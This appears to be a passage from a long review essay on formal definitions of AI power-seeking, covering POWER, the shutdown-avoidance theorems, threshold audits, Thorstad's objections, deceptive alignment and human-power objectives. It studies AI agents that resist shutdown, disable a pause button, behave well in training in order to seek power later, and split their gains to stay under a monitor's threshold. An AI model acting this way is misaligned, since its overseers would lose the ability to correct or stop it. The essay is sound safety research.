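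These definitions set no minimum amount of power-seeking. A robot police officer that pins down the wrong person but otherwise follows instructions may count as engaging in misaligned power-seeking, and Carlsmith chooses not to exclude such cases. Thorstad criticizes the word "misaligned" on similar grounds. A system that values people's drinking green tea slightly too much has an undesirable goal, so it is misaligned if misalignment is defined by goals, but it gives little reason to fear for humanity.

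Full PS-alignment is also very demanding. A system that would seek power on just one possible input lacks it, as does a system that would do so on half of them. Designers have a reason to want such a strict property, because with it they would not need to predict or control what the system encounters. Carlsmith says practical alignment is what ultimately matters, but he regards a system that would seize power in some possible circumstances as a warning sign about the whole project.

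Practical PS-alignment depends on both the system and its surroundings. The same system might have it in a sealed laboratory and lose it when connected to the internet. Designers can therefore achieve it by changing the system's objectives, restricting its inputs, or both.

Testing cannot establish either property directly. A system that seeks power on one input in a thousand still has about a 5 per cent chance of passing all of 3,000 random tests. If it then receives a billion inputs, it will seek power about a million times. A tester can report that the failure rate is probably below some figure, which is a graded result. To support the "never" in the definition, the tester needs other evidence, such as an understanding of how the system works.

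Carlsmith keeps his definition of misaligned behaviour in later work, which Thorstad quotes from 2025, but changes the emphasis. *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* describes the safety goal as avoiding a "loss of control" scenario, the extreme case of problematic power-seeking. *Giving AIs safe motivations*, a later essay in the same series, concentrates on "dangerous inputs", the contexts in which rogue behaviour could succeed. A system's conduct on these inputs matters far more than its conduct where it could do no damage, so this set is in some ways more useful than either of the original two.

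### Turning an amount into a verdict

Carlsmith's argument also uses a threshold to define a yes-or-no condition. One of its premises is that some deployed systems will seek power in unintended, high-impact ways, and he suggests that "high-impact" means causing more than a trillion dollars of damage, at 2021 prices, by 2070. The damage is summed across all such systems, so no single system has to reach the threshold. He leaves the baseline implicit, but it is presumably what would have happened without the power-seeking.

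Getting a yes-or-no answer from POWER requires the same four choices. The farsighted clown who steals and burns the money passes through states with a POWER of 4/5, 3/4 and 1/2. Here are some rules one could apply to him.

| Quantity | Baseline | Period | His score | Cut-off | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest POWER | none | after the start | 0.75 | 0.70 | yes |
| Highest POWER | none | after the start | 0.75 | 0.78 | no |
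| Highest POWER | none | including the start | 0.80 | 0.78 | yes |
| Highest POWER | none | after the fire | 0.50 | 0.70 | no |
| Difference in POWER | staying at home | just after the theft | +0.25 | 0.10 | yes |
| Difference in POWER | the start | just after the theft | −0.05 | 0.10 | no |

The first two rules differ only in the cut-off. The third has the same cut-off as the second but also includes the starting state, which is a mistake if the rule is meant to judge conduct. Everyone who begins the evening in the clown's position has a POWER of 0.80, so under the third rule even the man who stays at home counts as power-seeking before he has done anything.

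In this example, a sensible cut-off is easy to find. After the start, both thieves reach 0.75 and the man at home never exceeds 0.50, so any cut-off between those scores separates them. The choice would be much more arbitrary if a hundred agents had scores spread evenly from 0.50 to 0.75, because any cut-off in that range would separate some nearly identical agents.

A cut-off also has to change with the reward scale. With rewards from −1 to 1, the thief scores 0.50, and a cut-off of 0.70 on the original scale becomes 0.40. Someone who copied 0.70 from another study without checking the rewards would fail to classify the thief as power-seeking.

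### Scores near the line

Reducing a score to a yes-or-no verdict discards information. With a cut-off of 0.70, scores of 0.71 and 0.99 both become "yes", while 0.69 becomes "no". Someone who has only the verdicts can't rank the flagged agents or apply a different cut-off later.

Small changes in the assumptions can also reverse a verdict, including changes in the discount rate, γ, that are too small for most people to estimate. While the clown holds the money, his POWER is 2/3 + γ²/12, which equals 0.70 when γ is about 0.632. Under the first rule in the table, he is therefore power-seeking if γ is 0.64 but not if it is 0.63, even though he steals and burns the same money in both cases.

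Measurement error has the same effect. Suppose an auditor estimates a farsighted clown's POWER by drawing 100 random goals and averaging how well he could do at each. The true value is 0.75, and the estimate has a standard error of about 0.019. The auditor misses him in about 1 in 200 audits with a cut-off of 0.70, but in about 3 in 10 with a cut-off of 0.74. Drawing 10,000 goals would almost eliminate this error, but would not reduce uncertainty about γ or about which goals to draw from.

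Several cut-offs preserve more information than one. With cut-offs at 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80, the thief's verdicts are "yes", "yes" and "no", so his peak is between 0.70 and 0.80. A regulator could attach a different response to each cut-off, for example keeping a log, requiring a human review and shutting the agent down. If an agent's score keeps crossing a cut-off because of noise, the regulator can set one cut-off for raising an alarm and a lower one for cancelling it.

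An agent that knows about a threshold can adapt to it. Suppose an agent can take up to ten units of computing capacity, each worth 1 to it, and its owners fine it 5 for holding more than six. It will stop at six, because taking six leaves it with 6 and taking all ten leaves it with 5. If the fine is only 3, it will take all ten, which leaves it with 7. A charge on every unit would affect all ten, but this fine doesn't discourage the first six or, once the agent has decided to pay it, the last three.

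The agent can also stay under a threshold by dividing its gains. If the police investigate only thefts of more than $10,000, a thief can steal $9,999 a hundred times and keep $999,900. Adding up the thefts over a year would catch him, but perhaps only after several months. A longer period makes it harder to stay under the threshold by going slowly, while a shorter one gives an earlier warning, so a rule may need both. The owners can also keep the exact threshold secret, but then the rule no longer gives advance notice, which was one of the reasons for having it.

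### Acting on a graded score

Most of these problems arise when someone turns an amount into a yes-or-no answer. Defenders of yes-or-no definitions can argue that graded definitions don't avoid this step, because a graded score also needs a cut-off before anyone acts on it. If an agent scores 0.75, its owners still have to decide whether to leave it running or turn it off, and their decision treats 0.75 as either high enough to turn it off or not. If they never state a cut-off, outsiders can't check whether they apply the same one every time.

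Attainable utility preservation subtracts a graded penalty from the agent's reward, so the designer sets a threshold only indirectly, by choosing the strength of the penalty. The robot outside the storeroom, for example, takes the key only if this helps its task by more than about 0.11.

The reply shows that people have to make yes-or-no decisions about agents, but not that the definition itself must be yes-or-no. Different decisions call for different cut-offs. If shutting an agent down costs $10,000 and would prevent a harm of $1 million, shutdown is worthwhile when the probability of harm is above 1 per cent. A human review that costs $500 and would prevent the same harm is worthwhile above 0.05 per cent. An owner who knows that the probability is 0.3 per cent can therefore order the review and leave the agent running. If the owner knew only that the agent was "not power-seeking" under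 the 1 per cent cut-off, they would have no basis for ordering the review.

This calculation requires the probability that an agent with a given POWER score, such as 0.75, will hurt someone. That probability has to be estimated separately, because POWER does not measure it. A definition based on a yes-or-no property, such as whether any path runs from an agent's decision through the off-switch to its reward, requires no score conversion or cut-off.

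## What the definitions predict about behaviour

Agents don't always take the option that gives them more power, so a forecaster can't always predict their choices by ranking the options by power. Turner and colleagues devote an appendix to a case in which most goals favour the option with less POWER.

### Averages and votes

The traveller chooses between the hotel and the airport, with uniform random rewards and γ = 1. The hotel gives her more POWER (3/4 against 2/3), but going there first is the better plan for only 1/3 of her possible goals. This fraction is the action's optimality probability, the probability that it is optimal for a goal drawn from the distribution.

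We can see how the two measures can disagree by setting γ to 0.99 and sorting the traveller's goals by where she would most like to end up.

| Favourite place | Share of goals | Average gain per step from going to the hotel first |
|---|---|---|
| The hotel | about 1/3 | about +0.25 |
| One of the two destinations | about 2/3 | about −0.004 |

Travellers who like the hotel best gain a lot by going there. The others lose a little, because the stop delays them by one step. The average gain over all goals is about 0.08, which is roughly the difference in POWER, but skipping the hotel is better for two-thirds of the goals. Similarly, a committee of three would reject a proposal that gave one member £100 and cost the other two £1 each, even though the average gain would be nearly £33. Turner and colleagues describe POWER as depending on the mean of optimal value across goals, while optimality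 probability is more like a median.

The two measures also differ because the hotel's POWER is the same wherever the traveller came from, but whether she should go there depends on where she is now. In *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, Turner applies this to the choice between college and trade school. Trade school keeps all three careers open, but it is a detour for anyone who wants one of the two careers that require college. He wrote the post after two other researchers noticed that he had read too much into one of his theorems. The theorem linked how much a set of paths contributes to POWER with the chance that the set is optimal. Turner conceded that this was "a bit tautological", because calculating the contribution requires already knowing that chance.

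When a reader of the post asked about agents that can plan only a few steps ahead, Turner agreed that gaining power is a good heuristic for them. For example, a chess player who can't calculate to the end of the game does well to keep her pieces mobile. POWER may therefore predict the behaviour of agents with limited foresight better than it predicts the behaviour of the perfect planners in the theorems.

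### When more options do predict the choice

Turner and colleagues prove that more options do win the vote under certain conditions. One part of their Proposition 6.9 concerns POWER and resembles Tarsney's permuted inclusion. Another part concerns choices. It compares two actions, a and a′, and has two conditions:

- The plans that begin with a must include a relabelled copy of the plans that begin with a′.
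- No third action available now may lead to any of the places that a and a′ lead to.

If both conditions hold, a is at least as likely to be optimal as a′ for most goal distributions, at every discount rate. As before, "most" means a majority (or a tie) within every orbit.

The robot that can shut down or enter a workshop meets both conditions. Idling in the workshop is a relabelled copy of staying off, and no third action leads to any of these places. With uniform rewards, entering the workshop is optimal with probability

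1/2 + γ/4

which is 0.5 at γ = 0, 0.625 at γ = 0.5 and 0.75 at γ = 1.

The clown's theft does not meet the first condition. If he stays at home, he is in the same state at every later step. If he steals, he holds the money for one step and must then move on, so no plan that begins with the theft has the same pattern. The proposition therefore gives no result for him.

Theorem 6.13 does cover him, because it concerns only long-run behaviour. It applies at γ = 1, where an optimal agent maximises its average reward per step. The theorem describes each long-run pattern by the share of time that the agent spends in each state. Settling in a terminal state gives that state a share of 1, and alternating between two rooms gives each a share of 1/2. Let D and D′ be two sets of patterns available to the agent. If D contains a relabelled copy of D′, and the patterns in these sets have no states in common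 with any other pattern that could be best for some goal, then for most goal distributions the agent is at least as likely to end up in D as in D′.

For the clown, D contains the ashes and the two ways of life that the money allows, and D′ contains only the quiet life at home. Swapping "ashes" and "home" turns D′ into part of D, and no other long-run patterns exist. The theorem therefore implies a tendency towards the theft.

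The condition about shared states is easy to overlook. Suppose a robot can settle in a kitchen, settle in a bedroom, or go back and forth for ever between the kitchen and a corridor where it can't stop. Settling in the kitchen and settling in the bedroom may not be best equally often, even though each keeps the robot in a single room, because the kitchen is also part of the third option.

| Long-run pattern | Share of goals for which it is best (uniform rewards) |
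|---|---|
| Settle in the kitchen | 4/12 |
| Settle in the bedroom | 5/12 |
| Go between kitchen and corridor | 3/12 |

The kitchen comes second because a robot that likes the kitchen may like the corridor even more, and then going back and forth between the two is better than staying in the kitchen. No other pattern includes the bedroom. Theorem 6.13 doesn't apply here because one of the other patterns includes the kitchen.

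The theorem also predicts only where an agent ends up, not how it gets there. The traveller who sets out for the hotel can end up there or at either destination, while the one who goes straight to the airport can end up only at a destination. The theorem correctly implies that a traveller is at least as likely to end up in the larger set as in the smaller one. But both destinations are in both sets, so this doesn't show which way she will go first. The end point determines the first move only at a fork, where two actions lead to sets of long-run patterns that don't overlap. The clown is at a fork. Turner and colleagues think that forks are reasonably common in environments with irreversible actions. They show that POWER and the vote favour the same action at a fork if one set contains a copy of the other.

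Shutdown is their main application. The theorem implies that an agent with several places to settle tends not to settle in any particular one. A robot might still pass through the centre of a room, but it can't leave a terminal state, so if shutdown is a terminal state, the robot tends to avoid entering it. The fifth version of the paper gives an example with eleven squares, one of which represents shutdown. With independent and identically distributed rewards, shutdown is best for 1/11 of farsighted agents. If people will switch the agent off unless it prevents them, preventing them is optimal for the other 10/11, "no matter how complex the preventative action".

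That last claim depends on the agent being extremely farsighted. At γ = 1, the agent loses nothing by spending a long time resisting shutdown. At γ = 0.9, the first ten steps account for 65 per cent of the total weight the agent gives to its future, so under many goals it would do better to take a reward now than to spend ten steps resisting.

Proposition 6.9 and Theorem 6.13 both rank two options by how many goals favour each. They don't measure how much power either option gives or how strongly any goal favours it.

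### Agents that do not choose optimally

These results assume optimal choices, which real agents seldom make. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a condition on how an agent's choices change when its settings change. In the paper's simplified version of Pac-Man, the player is caught by a ghost, eats an apple or eats a cherry. The settings of an agent that maximises utility are the numbers it assigns to these three outcomes. If the numbers are 10, 5 and 0, there are six ways to assign them. Being caught gets the 10 in two of these and a fruit gets it in the other four, so twice as many assignments lead the agent to survive as to be caught.

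A decision procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if, whenever its settings make it favour the first set, rearranging those settings in a certain way makes it favour the second. If n such rearrangements exist and never produce the same settings twice, at least n times as many settings favour the second set as the first. Many procedures meet this condition, including some that have nothing to do with goals.

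| Procedure | Settings that favour being caught | Settings that favour survival | Retargetable towards survival? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the outcome with the highest of three different utilities | 2 of 6 | 4 of 6 | yes |
| Chooses one of the three outcomes at random | none | all | yes |
| Is caught if a number from 1 to 6 is 1, and otherwise survives | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 | yes |
| Is always caught | all | none | no |

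The theorem is about how many settings lead to each outcome, and it concerns power only when an agent needs power to reach the favoured outcomes. In the third procedure, for example, if the number 1 meant survival and the other five numbers meant being caught, the procedure would be retargetable towards being caught.

An agent's behaviour also depends on whether it chooses among actions or among final outcomes. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the player begins above a ladder and has five possible actions. Suppose the player will die unless it climbs down at once. A procedure that picks one of the five actions at random dies four times out of five, and one that assigns a separate reward to each action also dies under most settings of those rewards. A procedure that chooses among final outcomes tends to climb down, because nearly all the outcomes require it to be alive. Turner and Tadepalli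 think that an agent that chooses among actions is less worrying, but also less useful.

They then ask whether agents tend to leave the first room of the game. Far more screens are possible outside the room than inside it. Suppose 50,000 possible final screens require leaving and 1,000 require staying. For an agent that perfectly maximises the reward of the final screen, at least 50 times as many reward functions would then favour leaving as staying. Whether a learning algorithm tends to leave depends on its skill. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, explores too poorly to leave the room under any choice of rewards. A better explorer might stay for a key in the first room when keys are worth more than swords, and leave to get a sword when the two rewards are swapped.

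Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms are generally more retargetable, because people want algorithms that can learn many different tasks. In 2022 they thought agents trained by reinforcement learning were not yet dangerous in this way, because such agents could not learn the long sequences of actions needed to resist shutdown. This reason for thinking the agents safe becomes weaker as they improve.

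Retargetability is a yes-or-no property of a decision procedure or a training method. The conclusion it supports about behaviour is comparative and includes a number, n. This number is a ratio between counts of settings, so a high n doesn't mean that the agent seeks a lot of power.

### Rewards are not goals

The theorems on optimal policies treat a reward function as the agent's goal. Turner later added a warning to his online introduction to the theory, calling this a misconception that can seriously damage people's understanding of how AI works. Turner and Tadepalli make the same point more mildly in a footnote.

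In reinforcement learning, an algorithm adjusts an agent's parameters so that behaviour which led to high reward becomes more likely. The reward affects the direction and size of these adjustments, and Turner compares it to a learning rate that differs for each piece of data. This process doesn't guarantee that the trained agent will have reward as its goal, or any goal at all. For example, the CoinRun agent that kept running to the end of the level had been rewarded only for getting the coin.

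This limits what the theorems predict about behaviour. Suppose designers choose many reward functions at random and train one farsighted robot on each. Entering the workshop is optimal for three quarters of these reward functions. But if every robot has learned to go through the nearest door, they will all make the same choice, whatever their reward functions. We can expect three quarters of the robots to enter the workshop only if training reliably teaches each one the choice that is optimal for its reward function.

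Retargetability makes this requirement explicit. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that different rewards would give an advanced agent different internal goals, much as altering a person's reward circuitry would presumably change their priorities. They call this speculation. Their theorem therefore holds despite the warning, but applying it to a given training method requires showing that the method meets the theorem's condition.

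In an online exchange, Turner also changed his mind about whether to study optimal policies. His critic pointed out that a human with the best possible policy for reproducing would be born knowing an enormous amount, which tells us nothing about how people behave. The critic also suggested that neural networks might be good at learning rules and bad at learning to plan, in which case they could do well on almost any reward function without pursuing power as a means. Turner first defended the study of optimal policies as a simplified starting point, but later wrote that he had been very wrong to disagree. He still thinks we can learn something interesting from the theorems about agents that plan using an internal utility function. On this reading, the goal distribution should describe the goals agents learn, not the reward functions engineers write.

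### Trained agents and shutdown

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to take training into account. They start with all the reward functions under which the agent's behaviour in training would be optimal, which they call the training-compatible goal set. For CoinRun, the set includes goals that reward getting the coin and others that reward reaching the end of the level. They assume the agent learns a goal from this set, with each equally likely.

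The agent then faces a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. From there it cannot reach any state it visited in training. Its behaviour in training therefore does not constrain the rewards of the new states, and swapping those rewards always gives another goal in the set.

The proof uses such swaps. Suppose that a goal favours shutdown, and that the agent could instead go to a state that it can visit again and again. Rewards are never negative. The agent receives the reward for shutdown only once but can keep collecting the other state's reward. If it is farsighted enough for the discounted visits to add up to more than one, swapping the two rewards makes carrying on better than shutdown. If n states can play this part, at least n goals favour carrying on for each one that favours shutdown. The probability that the agent avoids shutdown is therefore at least

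n/(n + 1)

or 4/5 if there are four such states. The discount rate determines which states count. If the agent needs ten steps to reach a place where it can stay, the visits add up to more than one only when γ is above about 0.82.

How often it is best to avoid shutdown depends heavily on whether the agent collects the shutdown reward once or for ever. Turner and colleagues let an agent collect the reward of a terminal state for ever. Suppose the only alternative to shutdown is a room that the agent reaches in one step and can never leave. Both options lead to a single future, so neither offers more choice. If the agent collected either reward for ever, and the rewards were drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, each option would be best for half of goals. But if shutdown gives its reward only once and γ = 0.9, the room's reward counts ten times as much, and avoiding shutdown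 is best for 95 per cent of goals. With rewards between −1 and 0, avoiding shutdown would be best for only 5 per cent, because an agent that receives only penalties does better to stop. The avoidance in this example therefore comes from how the model gives rewards, not from the power that the agent keeps.

The graded quantity in the conclusion of Krakovna and Kramar's theorem is the probability that an agent makes a particular yes-or-no choice, not an amount of power. A forecaster can use this probability directly, unlike a count of reward functions. The theorem assumes that all training-compatible goals are equally likely, which is one of the assumptions Krakovna and Kramar would like others to relax or investigate.

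This assumption fits poorly with how learning usually works. Suppose a cleaning robot has learned to prefer clean rooms, and its owner moves it to a new building. A goal that rewards clean rooms in the old building and dirty rooms in the new one is consistent with everything the robot did in training. The theorem gives this goal as much weight as one that rewards clean rooms everywhere, although people train robots because such preferences often carry over. The CoinRun agent did learn an unintended goal, but it was a simple one that carried over to new levels, not an arbitrary assignment of rewards to new states. Krakovna and Kramar have thus answered the objection that the theorems leave out training, but the theorems still count implausible goals.

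### From some power to a catastrophic amount

Even an agent that is likely to seek power might not seek very much. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, builds an objection on this point, which he revised in 2026. He separates three claims that people often run together:

- **Goal Realization:** some things, such as resources, would help with a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations.
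- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

The first two claims could be true even if the third is false. According to Thorstad, Carlsmith's argument for existential risk from power-seeking AI depends on the third claim. The theorems do not establish that claim.

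An agent can value having more options and still stop adding them early. Suppose an agent does not yet know its goal and can choose among several terminal states, all with independent uniform rewards. It can add states to the list, but each addition reduces its reward by 0.01 per step. Adding a ninth state raises its POWER by 1/90, or about 0.011, which is more than the reduction. Adding a tenth would raise it by only 1/110, or about 0.009, so the agent stops at nine, even though ten states would give it more POWER.

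Thorstad calls his first detailed objection "premise shifting". The results about shutdown could support the claim that an agent will resist being switched off if its goals would lead it to disempower humanity, but they assume that the agent has such goals, which is what needed proving. The results about POWER don't assume this, but an agent can seek POWER without seeking to disempower humanity. It might, for example, want to be in a better position to save the whales. Turner and colleagues conjecture that farsighted optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but Thorstad says they give no extended argument for this. Turner and colleagues also say that they don't yet formally understand when POWER-seeking disempowers others. Thorstad also cites Gallow's suggestion that disempowering humans could reduce an agent's options, because it would have fewer agents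 to interact with.

One reply is that resisting shutdown is dangerous even if the agent doesn't want to rule anyone. People plan to correct a faulty system by switching it off, so a system that resists will go on making the same mistakes. This makes the theorems somewhat relevant to safety, but it supports only the claim that people would lose control of one system, which is much weaker than Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

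Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model offers a stronger reply, because it predicts how much an agent will take. In their Bit Universe, an agent that doesn't care about a region may strip it of nearly everything. In 2024 Thorstad answered that the model's designers choose how much the agent cares about each region, and could give the humans' region a high weight. In the earlier example, the humans' region H contains 101 and region A contains 000. If H has a weight of 2 and A has a weight of 1, the agent does best to burn a bit in A and use the energy to complete H, which reverses the flow of resources. Defenders can say that nobody knows how to write such a weight into a trained system. That may be right, but it is a claim about engineering that the model doesn't include or prove.

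Thorstad calls the Dreamland argument the "threat durability" objection. Suppose Dreamland has four states where the agent can stay, and the workshop still offers three futures. If each of these seven outcomes has an independent uniform reward, Dreamland is best for 4/7 of farsighted agents. Defenders of the theorems can reply that if agents value all four Dreamland states equally, Dreamland is best for only 1/4 of them.

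Thorstad's third objection, "motivational inertness", is that permuting an agent's values does not show how the agent will behave, as in his example of helping or robbing an old lady. In his 2024 paper, he also complains that the models treat agents as very clever but too simple-minded to respond to moral reasons, and that they assume almost nothing about designers, even though a forecaster needs to know about designers' choices.

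In the 2026 version, Thorstad supports his view with an informal test. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It refused to consider infecting everyone with tumours to speed up the research, and gave moral reasons. Thorstad accepts that training can produce unintended goals, as when an agent learned to collect keys instead of opening chests. But he thinks such errors become rarer as systems grow more capable and train on more varied data, and he says no known example comes close to what a catastrophe would require.

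*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives the best reply to this kind of evidence, arguing that an agent with harmful goals would behave well for as long as it expected people to penalise bad behaviour. Its good behaviour would earn high rewards in training, which would reinforce the harmful goals that motivated it. Once the agent noticed that training was over, it would seek power more directly. If so, we would expect a good answer to Thorstad's question from both a well-meaning model and a deceptive one, so the answer does little to tell them apart. But the argument assumes that the agent already has broad, harmful goals, so it explains how such goals could survive training but doesn't show how often they arise.

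Tarsney's work on near-absolute power comes closest to the amounts of power that worry people, although he says he isn't trying to defend the whole argument for catastrophic risk. His agents have random utilities, and swapping the utilities of any two outcomes gives an equally likely agent. Thorstad's reluctant bank robber breaks this symmetry because he sees being rich after a robbery as a different outcome from being rich without one, and reliably likes it less. If training gives AI systems an equally reliable aversion to taking power from people, they could turn down near-absolute power while agreeing that it would help with most of their other goals.

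## Applying the definitions to several agents and to language models

Most of the examples so far include no one who might react to the agent's actions. When other agents are present, what an agent can achieve depends on their policies as well as its own.

### What other agents change

Suppose two people choose from three cakes, which represent terminal states. The first person takes her favourite, and the second then takes whichever of the remaining two he prefers. Each person's reward for eating a given cake is uniform between 0 and 1. If the second person were alone, his POWER would be 3/4. When she chooses first, his POWER depends on how her tastes relate to his.

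| The first person's tastes | The second person's POWER |
|---|---|
| Opposite to his | 3/4 |
| Unrelated to his | 2/3 |
| Identical to his | 1/2 |

In all three rows he chooses between two cakes, so his empowerment after her choice is 1 bit each time. He loses nothing if she takes the cake he likes least, but a lot if she takes the one he wanted. "Identical" means that each wants to be the one who eats the same cake. If they only wanted somebody to eat it, they would have no conflict.

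When other agents are present, extra options can also hurt an agent that plans perfectly, which never happens when it is alone. Suppose a car is worth $9,000 to a buyer and $6,000 to its owner. The buyer signs a binding contract that stops him from paying more than $6,500 and shows it to the owner, who now does best to accept $6,500. Without the contract, the owner could have held out for more, so the buyer got a better deal by giving up options.

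POWER is hard to define for several agents because the best policy for each depends on the policies of the others. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road can both keep left or both keep right, and the model doesn't determine which. Such stable combinations of policies, called Nash equilibria, can differ in value to each agent, so "the best the agent could do" may have no single value.

### POWER for a human and an AI system

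Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, avoid this problem by making two agents learn in turn. (The second author writes under a username.) The first agent represents a human and the second a powerful AI system. For each reward function she might have, the human learns the best policy while the AI moves at random. Her policies then stay fixed, and the AI learns the best response to each of them for every reward function of its own. The idea is that a powerful AI would learn so fast that people would seem to stand still. The human's POWER is

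POWER_H(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V_H(s, γ) − R_H(s)]

V_H is the value of the human's fixed policy when the AI follows its learned policy, R_H is her reward in the present state, and E averages over pairs of reward functions. The AI's POWER has the same form, but only the AI's policy is optimal for the environment it acts in. The human's POWER measures how well her old policy works after the AI arrives. She might do better if she could adapt, so the definition can understate her power.

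The experiments use a maze with 31 open squares. Either agent can be on any square, which gives 31 × 31 = 961 joint states, and each agent has its own random reward for each joint state. To measure conflict, Harris and simonsdsuo calculate both agents' POWER in every joint state and correlate the two lists. If the agents always had the same reward function, they would have the same POWER everywhere and the correlation would be 1. With unrelated reward functions, the correlation was negative in all four versions of the experiment.

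| Discount rate | Agents can share a square | Agents cannot share a square |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.1 | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| γ = 0.99 | −0.32 | −0.45 |

Harris and simonsdsuo call two agents "instrumentally misaligned" when this correlation is below zero. On a smaller board of nine squares, the correlation was about −0.5 when the agents' goals were unrelated, and it reached zero only when their rewards had a correlation of about 0.2.

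The middle column is surprising, because agents that can share a square never block each other. They can affect each other only because rewards are assigned to joint states, which include both agents' positions. The human might like being at the exit when the AI is far away but not when it is beside her. Take a very short-sighted human who can move to either of two squares. If the AI has to stay where it is, she picks the better of two rewards, so her POWER is 2/3. If the AI is equally likely to be on either of two squares next, each of her moves gives her the average of two rewards, and the better of two such averages is only 37/60, or 0.617. The AI's extra option makes her results harder to control, although it doesn't remove any of her moves. The AI doesn't have this problem because it has learned her policy, and in the experiments its POWER hardly depended on where she was.

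If each agent cared only about its own square, the correlation in the middle column would be zero. The conflict there comes from assuming that the human has preferences about everything, including which square the AI is on.

The ban on sharing squares creates a more familiar kind of conflict. When both agents are short-sighted, each loses options by standing next to the other. In one adjacent position, the ban lowers the human's POWER from 0.680 to 0.640. The agents' shared interest in staying apart weakens the negative correlation. A farsighted AI, however, can trap the human in a dead-end corridor. The AI's POWER is highest, and the human's is low, when she is in the corridor and the AI is two steps away from blocking the exit. This effect appeared fairly abruptly as γ rose above 0.9.

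The correlation is −0.45 in both cases, although in one the agents mostly need to keep out of each other's way and in the other the AI can imprison the human. A correlation gives every joint state the same weight, regardless of how often the agents visit it, and doesn't show how much either agent stands to lose. It is also a property of two agents in an environment, not of their behavior. Harris and simonsdsuo had to look at the individual states to find the trap.

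### Measuring the power of people

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose making people's power the goal of an AI system. Their measure for one person in state s is

W(s) = log₂ Σ V(s, g)^ζ

The sum is over the goals g that the person might have. A goal is an event, such as ending up in one of a certain set of final states, and V is the probability that the person brings it about when trying to. Using probabilities puts everyone on the same scale from 0 to 1, so nobody counts for more by having stronger desires. The logarithm gives the result in bits, so someone who can achieve with certainty whichever of k goals they choose has log₂ k bits. For a perfectly rational person, the amounts from independent choices add up.

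The exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1, which lowers the score of unreliable options. The examples below use ζ = 2 and also show POWER with uniform rewards.

| What the person faces | Sum of V² | W in bits | POWER |
|---|---|---|---|
| A choice between two certain outcomes | 2 | 1 | 0.667 |
| A choice between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes | 1 | 0 | 0.617 |
| One certain outcome | 1 | 0 | 0.500 |
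| A coin toss between two outcomes, with no choice | 1/2 | −1 | 0.500 |

The measures differ in the lower rows. POWER is the same for a certain outcome and a coin toss that the person can't influence, but W is 1 bit lower for the coin toss. W is also the same for a choice between coin tosses as for a certain outcome with no choice, which seems harsh. With ζ = 1, W would be 1 bit for the choice between coin tosses, the same as for a choice between two certain outcomes. Heitzig and Potham accept the harsher result because they want the AI to reduce uncertainty for people.

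V also depends on the person's limits. The AI models people as partly following habits and social norms, and as sometimes choosing badly. It also assumes that people expect it to do the worst thing its commitments allow. Heitzig and Potham include this last assumption to give the AI a reason to make commitments, and say it isn't meant to be realistic.

Suppose someone wants a robot to do one of two errands, and the robot doesn't know which. If the robot picks an errand itself, W is 0. If it labels two buttons and commits to obeying them, W is 1 bit for a person who never makes mistakes. Without labels, the person can only press at random, and W is −1 bit. The robot therefore does best to label the buttons, and it doesn't need to guess what the person wants.

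But the person may press the wrong button. If they press the right one with probability p, the labelled buttons give 1 + 2 log₂ p bits, which is above 0 only if p is more than about 0.71. Below that, the robot would get a higher score by choosing the errand itself. Whether it leaves the decision to people therefore depends on its estimate of their competence, and a robot that underestimated them would take over decisions they could have made well.

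Under the same model of mistakes, the AI should limit how many options it offers. Suppose a person is about 20 times as likely to pick the right option as any particular wrong one. W is 0.86 bits with two options, peaks at 2.40 bits with 19, and falls to 1.51 bits with 100. An optimal agent's POWER, by contrast, would keep rising as options are added.

To combine people, Heitzig and Potham use

U = −(Σ 2^(−ξW))^η

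where the sum is over people. The AI tries to keep U high over time, but only approximately, because pushing a flawed measure to its maximum could be dangerous. With ξ (xi) = 1, the AI can't justify taking a person's last choice between two options. Suppose two people have 1 bit each, so that the sum is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. If one of them drops to 0 bits, that person alone contributes 1, and the total is more than 1 however much power the other gains.

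The exponent η (eta), also greater than 1, discourages large swings over time. Suppose that in one plan, one person has 1 bit and the other 2 bits today, and they change places tomorrow. In a second plan, both have 1 bit today and 2 bits tomorrow. The two plans would tie with η = 1 and no discounting, but the first is better with any higher η.

Heitzig and Potham tested the approach in a small gridworld, where a locked door stood between a human and the square she wanted to reach. The robot didn't know her goal, but in all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of her way. This supports the individual measure, but the experiment had only one human, so it couldn't test the rule for combining the measure across people.

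An AI that raises human power can still seek power for itself. Heitzig and Potham note that a robot might make discoveries that only it can understand, and so gain more power than the people it helps. It might even disable its pause button if it believed that people would be much worse off without its help. The people would then have more power by this measure, even though disabling a pause button is one of the behaviors that definitions of power-seeking are supposed to identify.

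Measuring other people's power does help with the clown. Suppose his victims can choose among four ways of using their money, which gives them 2 bits, and the theft leaves them with only one possible future, which gives them 0 bits. They remain at 0 after the fire, but would be back at 2 if he had returned the money. Comparing the clown's own POWER at the start and end of the evening couldn't distinguish him from a man who stayed at home, but the same comparison for his victims does. However, this measures the lasting harm to them, not what he was seeking.

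### Scoring power in text games

Researchers testing language models can't calculate optimal values for every possible goal, so they need simpler ways to measure power. An early example is MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that Pan and colleagues published in 2023. It has 134 text-based adventure games with more than 572,000 scenes, in which the player chooses from a list of actions. Labels on the actions mark deception, killing and other kinds of harm, as well as gains in power.

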